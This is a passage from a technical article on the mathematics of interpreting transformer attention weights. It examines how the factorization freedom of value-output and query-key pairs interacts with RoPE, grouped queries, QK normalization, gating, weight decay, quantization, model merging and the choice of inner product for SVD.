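GPT-2 also adds a bias b_V to each value, and S must multiply this bias too. Since the attention weights sum to one, averaging b_V over tokens gives b_V. The head therefore adds the same vector W_O b_V at every position, wherever it attends. Morrow notes that training can determine only the sum of the layer's output bias b_O and these vectors from all its heads, so moving a constant from one to another doesn't change the layer's output.

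Including biases through an extra input coordinate adds W_Ob_V to the OV product as an extra column, which depends on how the model happens to split the total bias between its value and output biases. Decomposing W_OW_V without this column and reporting the total bias separately avoids the problem.

### Rotary encoding

The freedom of the query-key pair is much smaller in models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Tran and colleagues describe as widely adopted in leading models. RoPE groups the d_h coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation. The score for two tokens a distance Δ apart is

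x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K x_s

where R_Δ contains one 2 × 2 rotation per pair. Replacing W_K by SW_K and W_Q by (S⁻¹)ᵀW_Q puts S⁻¹R_ΔS in the middle. For the scores to stay the same at every distance, S must satisfy R_ΔS = SR_Δ for every Δ.

Because RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at a different speed, S can't mix one pair with another. Within a pair, the only matrices that commute with rotations have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so they combine a rotation with a change of scale. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d_h in total. For a head dimension of 128, the number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128. Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem, the query and key matrices have no other freedom. The value and output matrices keep all of their freedom, since RoPE doesn't rotate the values.

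So in a RoPE model, the coordinate pairs of queries and keys are meaningful. Each pair reads from a particular plane in the residual stream, and an analyst can compare these planes between heads without accounting for S.

The product W_QᵀW_K describes only the scores at distance zero. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) measured how much the full product W_QᵀR_ΔW_K differs from it at distances 1, 2, 4 and so on. The difference was generally smaller in heads that behaved more like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. An SVD of W_QᵀW_K alone can't show that heads vary in this way.

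### Grouped queries

Many models use grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values to save memory. Llama 2 70B, for example, has 64 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of key and value matrices. If S changes a shared W_V, the output matrices of all eight heads in that group must change to cancel the effect. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes this for the case where S is a rotation.

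The table gives the number of redundant weights in one layer with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B.

| Design | Query-key pairs | Value-output pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention, 64 heads | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Eight groups, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Eight groups with RoPE | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Morrow compares the first two query-key counts when discussing this model, but Morrow's formula for grouping combined with RoPE allows one number per coordinate in each group, which gives 8 × 128 = 1,024. Altogether, less than 0.1% of the layer's attention weights are redundant. However, each shared W_V still has its own unrestricted S, so its singular vectors are as arbitrary as in GPT-2.

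All eight heads in a group use the same W_V, so they read from the same 128-dimensional space. Nearly identical read spaces in their OV products are therefore not evidence that the heads learned similar functions. Their individual read directions can still differ, because each head's W_O weights the shared values differently.

Editing a shared matrix also affects the other heads that use it. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) weakens the largest singular terms of a head's QK product and puts the whole change into the query matrix. The shared key matrix stays the same, so the edit doesn't affect the other heads in the group.

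Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 combine grouped queries with RoPE. One can still decompose each head's OV product separately in these models, but decomposing the QK product requires the extra care described above.

### Normalized queries and keys

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalize each query and key before taking their dot product. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced the idea, and *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) explains that it reduces the instability that growing attention scores can cause in large training runs. In the common version, which *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out, the model divides each query and key by the root mean square (rms) of its entries and then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. Leaving out RoPE and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score before division by √d_h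 is

x_tᵀ (W_QᵀΓW_K) x_s / (rms(W_Qx_t) · rms(W_Kx_s))

where Γ is a diagonal matrix containing the products of the query and key gains.

The numerator resembles an ordinary QK score, but the denominator depends on the lengths of the query and key, which the product doesn't determine. Suppose all gains are 1, and a query and a key are both (0, 1). With the S from the plural example, the key becomes (1, 1), while (S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the query at (0, 1). Their dot product is still 1, but the key is √2 times as long, so the normalized score falls by 29%.

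Two heads with the same QK product can therefore attend differently. A query's rms divides all of that query's scores equally, so it changes only how sharply the head concentrates its attention. The key's rms varies from token to token, so it can change which token gets the most attention. To describe the scores completely, we need W_QᵀΓW_K as well as W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K, which determine the rms of the queries and keys.

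If all the gains are equal, S can only be a rotation or reflection, apart from its overall scale. Unequal gains restrict S further, because a rotation would mix coordinates that the model scales differently. RoPE adds another restriction.

Normalization also lets one multiply W_Q by 10 without changing W_K or the scores, which plain attention doesn't allow. This multiplies every singular value of the QK product by 10, so the absolute size of those singular values doesn't measure how strongly the head attends. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes a related effect on the input side, where lengthening a token's stream vector leaves its query unchanged.

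### Gates before the output matrix

None of this affects the value-output pair, but a gate between W_V and W_O does. Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has such gates in its standard attention layers. After averaging the values, the head multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the token that receives the output. If G_t is the diagonal matrix of these gates at token t, then

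output at t = W_O G_t Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s

Changing the pair of factors replaces G_t with S⁻¹G_tS. The output stays the same for every input only if G_tS = SG_t. For row i and column j, this means gᵢSᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼgⱼ, so Sᵢⱼ must be zero whenever gates i and j can differ. S is therefore diagonal, so it can change the scale or sign of a value coordinate but can't mix it with another. Reordering the coordinates also preserves the output if the gates are reordered in the same way.

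In the plural example, suppose the gates for "were" are 0.5 and 1. The original pair gives 0.5 × 2o₁ + o₂ = o₁ + o₂. The new pair gives 0.5 × 3o₁ + (o₂ − o₁) = 0.5o₁ + o₂, so the two pairs are no longer equivalent.

With gates, the individual rows of W_V are meaningful, and a label such as "plural" for one value coordinate no longer depends on an unstated choice of S. The OV product becomes less informative because the matrix acting on the attended tokens is now W_O G_t W_V, which changes with t. An SVD of W_O W_V describes this matrix only when all the gates are equal. Otherwise, the SVD may combine coordinates that the gates switch on and off separately.

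A gate with just one number for the whole head would leave the pair of value and output matrices its full freedom, because it would multiply the head's entire output by that number.

### Why MLP layers are different

An MLP layer also multiplies by one matrix and then another, but it applies an activation function to each neuron in between, which prevents most choices of S from cancelling. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If the same S acts first, the inputs become (0, −1), ReLU turns them into (0, 0), and S⁻¹ can't turn that back into (1, 0). *GaugeQuant* notes that the output matrix can undo a rotation applied after the activation function, but the input weights can't absorb it, so the model would have to compute the rotation every time it runs.

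The activation function determines which weight changes still leave the network's output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the main cases. If every neuron in a layer uses the same function, one can reorder the neurons, as long as each keeps its input and output weights. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, since ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z). With tanh, one can instead flip the signs of both the input and output weights. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, for instance when a neuron never switches on and its exact weights don't affect the output.

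According to Theus and colleagues, reordering the neurons is the only freedom of this kind for an MLP with GELU, the activation function GPT-2 uses. Reordering rearranges the rows of the MLP input matrix, and therefore the entries of its left singular vectors, but leaves the singular values and read directions unchanged. Millidge and Black could therefore decompose that matrix by itself, which wouldn't make sense for W_V.

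Llama-style models use a different design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u. The neuron passes the dot product g·x through a smooth activation function, multiplies the result by a second dot product, u·x, and writes the product along its output direction. Kim shows that one can multiply u by a positive number and divide the output weights by the same number without changing the neuron's output. A negative number works too, because the output is proportional to u·x.

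In a SwiGLU layer, an analyst can take the SVD of the matrix of g vectors as it stands, but the SVD of the matrix of u vectors depends on an arbitrary scale for each neuron. For example, if two neurons have u vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), tripling the second vector and dividing that neuron's output weights by three leaves the layer's output unchanged but turns the top read direction by about 12°.

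## Standard forms for the value and output matrices

A head's function determines its OV product but not the value and output matrices themselves, so studying W_V or individual value coordinates requires choosing a pair. A canonical form is a rule for choosing one. The common forms start from the SVD of the product and differ only in how they divide the singular values between the two matrices.

### The forms in TransformerLens

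Write the OV product as W_O W_V = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the d_h terms that can be nonzero. U and V then have d rows and d_h columns, and Σ is a d_h × d_h diagonal matrix. The method refactor_factored_attn_matrices, in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, replaces the trained pair with

W_V = ΣVᵀ  and  W_O = U

The library uses row vectors, so its formulas are the transposes of these. Value coordinate i is now σᵢ(vᵢ·x), the amount that term i adds along uᵢ. The matrix S = UᵀW_O converts any full-rank pair to this form. The columns of W_O lie in the span of U's columns, so UUᵀW_O = W_O. Therefore W_O S⁻¹ = U and S W_V = UᵀW_O W_V = ΣVᵀ.

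The documentation's reason for this choice is that W_O no longer changes lengths, so the averaged value vector is exactly as long as the vector the head writes to the stream.

For queries and keys, the same method splits the singular values evenly. If UΣVᵀ is now the SVD of the QK product, the new matrices are

W_Q = √Σ Uᵀ  and  W_K = √Σ Vᵀ

where √Σ has the square roots of the singular values on its diagonal. The documentation explains that there is no obvious asymmetry between queries and keys that would favour putting more into one of them. A separate method, make_even, in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, applies the even split to any product. For a value-output pair it gives W_V = √Σ Vᵀ and W_O = U√Σ.

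The head from the previous section that reads plural and past tense has singular values 2 and 1. The table lists four equivalent sets of weights for it, and the last column gives the sum of the squared weights in each set.

| Pair | Rows of W_V | Columns of W_O | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0, …), (0, 1, …) | o₁, o₂ | 7 |
| After the change by S | (2, 1, …), (0, 1, …) | o₁, o₂ − o₁ | 9 |
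| All singular values in W_V | (2, 0, …), (0, 1, …) | o₁, o₂ | 7 |
| Even split | (√2, 0, …), (0, 1, …) | √2 o₁, o₂ | 6 |

The original pair happens to be in the first TransformerLens form. Starting from the second row of the table gives the same two forms, up to sign, so the misleading label "words with a grammatical ending" disappears.

TransformerLens sets value biases to zero and adds each head's constant output W_O b_V to the layer's output bias. Query and key biases are harder to handle because they multiply each other and the weights. TransformerLens appends them to W_Q and W_K as an extra column, decomposes the product of the enlarged matrices, and splits the result back into weights and biases.

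This has two side effects. The rows of the new W_Q are perpendicular only when the bias entry is included, so they aren't exactly the singular vectors of W_QᵀW_K. They also depend on the key bias, which has no effect on the head. A key bias adds the same number to all the scores of a given query, which doesn't change the softmax. Morrow proved this and found that the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero in training. Setting the key bias to zero before refactoring would remove this dependence.

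TransformerLens folds in normalization gains and value biases by default, but it labels the method experimental and leaves it off. Decomposing W_V from a model loaded with the standard settings therefore still gives the singular vectors of an arbitrary factor. The query-key form is also unsuitable for models with RoPE, because the required S would generally mix RoPE's coordinate pairs.

### What a form based on the SVD leaves open

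Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ negates row i of W_V and column i of W_O, so it also negates value coordinate i for every token. Both sign choices satisfy the rule.

To find the ambiguity that remains in the first form, suppose that S turns one valid version into another. The new output matrix US⁻¹ must have orthonormal columns, so S must be orthogonal. The new value matrix SΣVᵀ must still satisfy W_V W_Vᵀ = Σ², so SΣ² = Σ²S. As with rotations of singular vectors, this makes Sᵢⱼ zero unless σᵢ = σⱼ. If the singular values are all different, S must be diagonal with entries ±1. In GPT-2 medium, the form therefore reduces 4,096 free numbers per head to 64 choices of sign. If some singular values are equal, S can also rotate the corresponding singular vectors among themselves. The same argument works for the even split.

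When several singular values are nearly tied, a small change in the weights can rotate the value coordinates in that cluster or swap two of them in the ordering. Value coordinate 12 before fine-tuning may then have little to do with coordinate 12 afterwards. A label for a coordinate in either form is a label for a singular term, so it needs the same checks of sign and gap.

### What gradient descent conserves

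Training might already favour one of these pairs, in which case refactoring would be unnecessary. In the simplest model of training, gradient flow, the weights follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. The loss depends on W_V and W_O only through M = W_O W_V. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to M, the chain rule gives

dW_V/dt = −W_OᵀG  and  dW_O/dt = −G W_Vᵀ

The product rule then gives the same expression for two different quantities:

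d(W_V W_Vᵀ)/dt = −W_OᵀG W_Vᵀ − W_V GᵀW_O = d(W_OᵀW_O)/dt

So the difference D = W_V W_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O never changes. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove this for every head, along with the matching law for queries and keys. For a layer with one head, they show that every other conserved quantity is a function of these two differences. It is an open question whether that holds for several heads.

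The law by itself doesn't select a form, because the random starting weights determine D. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, does more. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the flow equations gain the terms −λW_V and −λW_O, and the result is

dD/dt = −2λD,  so  D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0)

The imbalance disappears exponentially, and the pair approaches a balanced factorization, with W_V W_Vᵀ = W_OᵀW_O. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, derive this decay and show that every balanced pair has the form

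W_V = R√Σ Vᵀ  and  W_O = U√Σ Rᵀ

for some orthogonal matrix R. This is the even split with an arbitrary rotation of the value space. It also has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given product, which is why the even split has the lowest total in the table. Weight decay cannot choose R. As Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, point out, rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. Of the 4,096 free numbers in a GPT-2 medium head, balance fixes 2,080 and leaves 2,016 angles. Individual value coordinates are therefore still arbitrary in a perfectly balanced head.

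The read directions, however, are not. In a balanced head,

MᵀM = W_Vᵀ(W_OᵀW_O)W_V = W_Vᵀ(W_V W_Vᵀ)W_V = (W_VᵀW_V)²

A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, up to the choice of basis when eigenvalues repeat. So the right singular vectors of W_V alone are the read directions of the OV product, and the singular values of W_V are the square roots of the product's singular values. The same calculation with MMᵀ shows that W_O alone gives the write directions.

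Grouped-query attention changes this result. If eight heads share one W_V, gradient flow conserves W_V W_Vᵀ minus the sum of the eight heads' W_OᵀW_O matrices. When this difference is zero, the SVD of W_V gives the read directions of the eight OV products stacked into one tall matrix. An individual head's OV product can have different read directions.

Kobayashi and colleagues show that in a balanced pair, weight decay penalizes the sum of the product's singular values, which tends to remove the small ones. In a two-layer linear network with idealized data, it lowers each singular value by λ, or to zero if the value is below λ. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention weights also left each product with fewer sizable singular values. Singular vectors whose values have shrunk almost to zero are nearly arbitrary, even in a well-balanced head.

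### Whether real training follows the law

Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps. Each step of size τ changes D only by terms of order τ², but these changes add up over training. Marcotte and colleagues confirmed this scaling for the query and key matrices of a transformer trained on film reviews.

Adam is a more serious problem because it scales each weight's update separately, so the two sides of the product-rule calculation no longer cancel. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. They found numerically that it conserves nothing in a two-layer linear network or an attention layer, except when both factors are single numbers, in which case the difference of their absolute values stays constant.

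AdamW also failed to conserve the query-key imbalance in Morrow's small Shakespeare model, which trained for 5,000 steps. The balance of total squared weight shifted towards the queries in some heads and towards the keys in others, most of all in the first layer. Adding weight decay to plain gradient descent made the imbalance shrink slowly. Morrow also measured how much of each update lay along directions that leave the QK product unchanged to first order. The expected share for a random update is 1/(2H), where H is the number of heads, and AdamW came closest to it.

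Morrow's "rebalancing" periodically replaces the query and key matrices. It takes the SVD of each QK product, splits the singular values evenly between the two factors, and rotates both factors together to keep them as close as possible to the old weights. The imbalance between the factors dropped to zero at each replacement and grew back in between. Clearing Adam's stored averages without changing the weights did not have this effect, so the drop came from changing the weights. These experiments cover only queries and keys.

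Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with AdamW to recall which of 20 tokens had followed a given one. The imbalance between the value and output matrices fell towards zero whenever they used weight decay, and it fell faster with stronger decay. Morrow's result may differ partly because of the length of training. With Morrow's learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by at most 0.01%, so at least e⁻¹, or 37%, of the initial imbalance would remain after 5,000 steps even if Adam had added none. A run of 500,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.00015 would reduce the initial imbalance by a factor of about three million, leaving only what Adam had added recently.

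There is also some evidence that W_V and W_O are close to balanced in a large model, LLaMA 2 7B. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, in the first head of every layer, the squared length of each row of W_V mostly agreed with that of the matching column of W_O. Across all heads, the sum of the product's singular values nearly equalled half the sum of squared weights, and the two are exactly equal in a balanced pair.

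But even unrelated matrices can nearly pass both checks. For two independent random matrices with the dimensions of a head in this model (d = 4096 and d_h = 128) and entries of the same typical size, the squared row and column lengths would typically differ by about 3%, and the sum of singular values would fall only about 0.8% short of its limit. Yet D would still be about a quarter of the size of W_V W_Vᵀ, because its many small off-diagonal entries add up. Matching lengths are better evidence if they vary widely within a head, since the lengths of unrelated matrices would not vary together.

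The SVD of W_V needs a tighter balance than this. By a first-order estimate, the share of vⱼ that separates the i-th read direction of W_V from that of the product is

√(σᵢσⱼ) Dᵢⱼ / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

in size, with D written in the basis of W_V's left singular vectors. For neighbouring singular values that differ by 4.4%, the earlier estimate for an OV product in GPT-2 medium, an entry Dᵢⱼ equal to 1% of σᵢ already turns the vector by about 6.5°. An analyst who has both factors should decompose the product, which costs little more. If only W_V is available, its singular vectors are a reasonable guess at the read directions in a model trained for a long time with weight decay, provided that the gaps are wide.

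### Choosing a pair for compression or merging

An SVD-based form makes each value coordinate correspond to one singular term. However, mixing the terms across coordinates can be better for storing a model in few bits. A four-bit format has to cover the largest entry in a group of numbers, so one outlier leaves only coarse steps for the rest. A 45° rotation turns the value vector (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length but a 29% smaller largest entry. Putting all the singular values into W_V tends to create outliers in the coordinates with large σᵢ.

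GaugeQuant, the method of Bento and Seabra, learns a rotation of the value space that reduces such outliers. During a short period of further training, it adds a penalty on large activations that can change only the rotation, not the model's weights. Afterwards it merges the rotation into W_V and W_O, so the rotation adds no computation when the model runs. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The middle column is a control with the same further training but no rotation.

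| Model and weight format | Original | Further training only | GaugeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 16-bit | 9.24 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, four-bit | 25.62 | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, 16-bit | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, four-bit | 11.16 | 13.22 | 5.45 |

The rotation makes no visible difference at 16 bits, as expected from the algebra. It helps a great deal at four bits, but that result comes from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. With activations also in four bits, average accuracy on five reasoning tests, compared with the control, rose from 39.95% to 42.25% for the Qwen model and fell from 60.86% to 59.40% for LLaMA. GaugeQuant also rotates the MLP activations, which makes the MLP block take 3.2–5.1% longer to run. Bento and Seabra don't report the effect of the value rotation alone.

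The choice of pair also matters when merging two models by averaging their weights. If a head has matrices (W_O, W_V) in one model and (−W_O, −W_V) in the other, it computes the same function in both, but the averaged matrices are zero. Converting each model separately to an SVD-based form wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the sign of each coordinate would still be arbitrary. The two value spaces have to be aligned with each other before averaging.

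Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, first pair the heads of two models by comparing their QK and OV products. They then learn an invertible change of the value space for each head in both models, along with changes to other parts of the network, so that mixtures of the two sets of weights have low loss. They measure the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average loss at its ends.

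| Alignment | ViT-Base (images) | Pythia-160M (text) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 6.28 |
| Matching the weights only | 6.50 | 6.04 |
| Full learned alignment | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Full, without the value-output changes | 1.17 | 0.37 |

Leaving out the value-output changes doubled the barrier for the language model. When Li and Shen allowed only rotations inside the attention heads, the barrier for the image model rose only from 0.82 to 0.88. Such a small rise would be expected if both models were already close to balanced, but it could also be because rotations are easier to optimize.

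Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, looked for the equivalent weights that give the smallest compressed file. On SmolLM2-135M, whose compressed file is about 208 million bytes, changes to value-output pairs and MLP layers that kept the sampled outputs exactly the same saved only 14,416 bytes. Exact equality is a strict requirement because rounding the new weights for storage can change the outputs slightly. Rounding can also change the outputs when weights are refactored for interpretation, so it is safer to compute and keep the refactored weights in 32-bit precision.

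## How normalization and the choice of inner product change the singular vectors

The SVD of a product such as W_O W_V does not depend on how the product is factored, but it still depends on the inner product, the rule used to compute lengths and angles. An SVD's read directions must be perpendicular, and the first is the input direction that the matrix stretches most. Both properties depend on the inner product. The usual choice is the dot product xᵀy. Any other inner product has the form xᵀAy, where A is a symmetric matrix with xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero x.

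### Rescaling one coordinate

The matrix M from earlier has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If we double the first coordinate of the previous layer's output and halve M's first column to compensate, the new matrix has rows (1.5, 0) and (2, 5), and the two layers together still compute the same function.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 6.71 and 2.24 | 5.42 and 1.38 |
| Angle of the top read direction | 45° | 66.6° |
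| Angle of the top write direction | 71.6° | 83.7° |

Part of the change in the read direction is only a change of units. A dot product with (a, b) in the new coordinates equals a dot product with (2a, b) in the old ones, and this conversion turns 66.6° into 49.1°, which still differs from 45°. The write direction has also moved by 12°, although the output coordinates did not change. The two decompositions therefore split the same map into different terms.

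Changing the input coordinates from x to Tx turns M into MT⁻¹. Decomposing MT⁻¹ is equivalent to decomposing M with input lengths measured by A = TᵀT. If M is invertible, choosing T = M gives the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. If the inner products for both inputs and outputs can be chosen freely, only the number of nonzero singular values is fixed, and this number is the rank of the matrix. An OV product reads from and writes to the same stream, so the change of coordinates turns it into TMT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as M but generally different singular values.

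### Folding and centring

Transformers contain a rescaling of this kind. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the stream before each attention and MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries, divides the result by its root mean square, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the mean subtraction and usually the bias.

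Let Γ now be the diagonal matrix of the gains before an attention layer, and n the normalized stream vector. Apart from biases, the value is W_VΓn. Folding stores W_VΓ as the new value matrix and sets the gains to 1, and it does the same for the query and key matrices. The two products become

OV: W_O W_V Γ  and  QK: Γ W_QᵀW_K Γ

If all the gains are equal, they only multiply the singular values by a constant. Unequal gains also rotate the singular vectors, as in the 2 × 2 example.

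Folding the gains into the weights is useful because it removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a gain and halving the matching columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V changes the unfolded OV product, but not the folded product or the network's function. The folded product's read directions also apply directly to the normalized stream, whereas those of the unfolded product apply to a rescaled copy of it.

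Centring removes a direction that LayerNorm ignores. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which deletes the part of the stream along (1, 1, …, 1), so anything a head writes along that direction has no effect on later layers. Suppose one term of a raw OV product has a singular value of 10 and writes exactly along that direction, while the next has a singular value of 3 and writes perpendicular to it. Centring deletes the first term, which looked dominant, and leaves the second as the largest. One can also centre the reading weights, because the normalized input has no component along that direction. In an RMSNorm model, centring the reading weights would change the predictions, and TransformerLens recommends turning it off when folding RMSNorm.

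The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists folding and centring among the default steps when loading a model. Folding also merges the final normalization's gains into the unembedding matrix, which can reorder the word list for a singular vector even if the vector itself stays the same. Another step centres the unembedding, which subtracts the same number from every word's score and so doesn't change the order of the list or the predicted probabilities.

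These defaults are a likely reason TransformerLens' SVDInterpreter doesn't reproduce the original post very well, though the documentation doesn't give the cause. If Millidge and Black decomposed the raw GPT-2 weights, the tool decomposes a different matrix and applies a different unembedding to the result. Loading the model with from_pretrained_no_processing, which turns all of these steps off, would test this explanation. The tool's results also vary across devices, which folding doesn't explain but sign flips and leftover vectors could.

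The default has since changed. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new way of loading models that keeps the raw weights unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode(). An old SVD script that switches to the new loading call without adding this line will still run, but it will decompose a different matrix. TransformerLens' guide, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, recommends processed weights for attributing word scores to parts of the model, because raw weights give wrong attributions. The same advice should also apply to projecting a write direction onto the vocabulary, which is a closely related calculation. Anyone publishing a list of singular vectors needs to state how the weights were processed before the decomposition.

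### The case for the ordinary inner product

Folding does not by itself justify using the ordinary dot product on the folded matrices. The best argument for the dot product starts from the normalization. Before reading the stream, every layer divides the stream vector x by its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x, so the network itself computes ordinary lengths.

The argument then asks which linear changes of the stream leave the network's function intact. Suppose every stream vector x becomes Tx. The next layer now receives Tx/rms(Tx), and some matrix B, merged into its reading weights, has to recover x/rms(x). This requires

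BTx = x · rms(Tx)/rms(x)

for every x. The left side is linear in x, and a linear map that sends every vector to a multiple of itself must use the same multiple k throughout. So rms(Tx) = k · rms(x) for every x, and T is k times an orthogonal matrix. (This assumes that the layers together make use of every direction in the normalized vector.) The factor k multiplies everything written to the stream, and the next normalization removes it, apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The absolute size of the OV singular values is therefore arbitrary up to one factor shared by the whole model, but their ratios are not.

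Several engineering methods rely on the freedom to rotate the residual stream. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models in four bits, rotates the stream after absorbing the gains into neighbouring matrices. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes the same symmetry as one coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream. The gains must be absorbed first because a rotation would make a diagonal matrix of unequal gains non-diagonal. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay explicit and distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only orthogonal changes left are reorderings and sign flips.

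LayerNorm needs one more step because subtracting the mean singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Theus and colleagues rewrite LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm, then absorb the centring into the layers before it. The argument then also applies to GPT-2.

The last step is that rotations do no harm to an SVD. If Q rotates the stream, an OV product M = UΣVᵀ becomes

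QMQᵀ = (QU)Σ(QV)ᵀ

Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates each singular vector with it. The same holds for the QK product. The unembedding W_U becomes W_UQᵀ, so the word scores of a write direction, W_UQᵀQuᵢ = W_Uuᵢ, do not change. Two people who receive differently rotated copies of a model will therefore get the same word lists, apart from signs and near ties.

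How much this proves depends on the normalization. Without layernorms, any invertible T would leave the network's function intact, and nothing in the stream would favour the ordinary dot product. A comment under Millidge and Black's post defends linear methods by pointing out that the matrices that read from and write to the stream are linear "if we ignore the layernorms!", but ignoring them also removes any reason to prefer that dot product.

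Invariance under rotation rules out lengths that depend on particular coordinates, such as counting the first coordinate double, but it allows lengths computed from the model or its data. For example, let C be the average of xxᵀ over a large body of text. After a rotation Q, C becomes QCQᵀ, so an SVD with lengths weighted by C would also keep its singular values, and its singular vectors would rotate with the coordinates. The ordinary inner product is a sensible default because it is well defined and requires no data, but other well-defined choices exist. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the idea that concepts correspond to directions, treating it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

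### Lengths weighted by the data

The main objection to ordinary lengths is that a network's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose one term has σ = 5 but the inputs have a typical component of only 0.1 along its read direction, while another term has σ = 1 and a typical input component of 2. Their typical outputs are 0.5 and 2, so the term with the smaller singular value produces an output four times as large.

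Researchers who compress models by dropping singular terms met this problem in practice. *SVD-LLM* (2024) reports that plain SVD severely damages accuracy because input activations vary so much, and decomposes a reweighted matrix instead. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) sets out the reasoning. If the columns of X are the inputs from a sample of text and M′ is the compressed matrix, the squared error in the outputs is

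‖(M − M′)X‖² = ‖(M − M′)L‖², where LLᵀ = XXᵀ

and ‖·‖² here means the sum of squared entries. The best M′ of a given rank therefore comes from truncating the SVD of ML and multiplying the result by L⁻¹.

The rescaled matrix in the first example also illustrates this method. If the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and the first is typically half the size of the second, L is proportional to the diagonal matrix with entries ½ and 1. ML is then proportional to the matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (2, 5). On such data, keeping one ordinary singular term of M loses 10% of the squared output, compared with 6.1% for one weighted term.

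However, the read vectors are no longer perpendicular after the weighting is undone. In the example, they end up about 119° apart. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) describes the same effect in SVD-LLM, where only the write vectors stay orthonormal. *GA-SVD* (2026) also weights the output side, according to how sensitive the model's generated text is to each output direction.

This approach has become standard for compression, as *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) notes. That is good evidence that ordinary singular values are a poor guide to how much each term contributes on typical text, but it doesn't show that the weighted vectors are easier to interpret. The weights depend on the text sample and can hide rare events. If one token in 10,000 has a component of 10 along some direction and all others have none, the root mean square is 0.1. The weighted decomposition would then rank this direction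 as low as one whose component is always 0.1, even if the rarely used direction is the only one that matters for some unusual topic.

### Why a learned vector may differ from its feature

For attention scores there is a more precise reason to consider the data. Franco and colleagues analyse a head that should attend when a feature x₁ is present in the query token and a feature y₁ is present in the key token. A feature here is a fixed vector that stands for some property. Each token is a sum of features, and each feature appears independently with probability p. Let C_X be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the query features, and C_Y the same for the key features. Their Theorem 1 states that if both matrices are invertible, training converts the QK product into

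α(C_X⁻¹x₁)(C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive number α. It has rank one, so its singular vectors are u₁ ∝ C_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ C_Y⁻¹y₁. They are the features multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, an operation known as whitening.

A head has to detect x₁ without reacting to other features that overlap with it. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then C_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75). This vector is an ideal detector because its dot product is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. But it points 37° away from x₁, so a word list made from it would favour words opposed to x₂, which are unrelated to what the head detects. Multiplying the singular vector by C_X gives back x₁.

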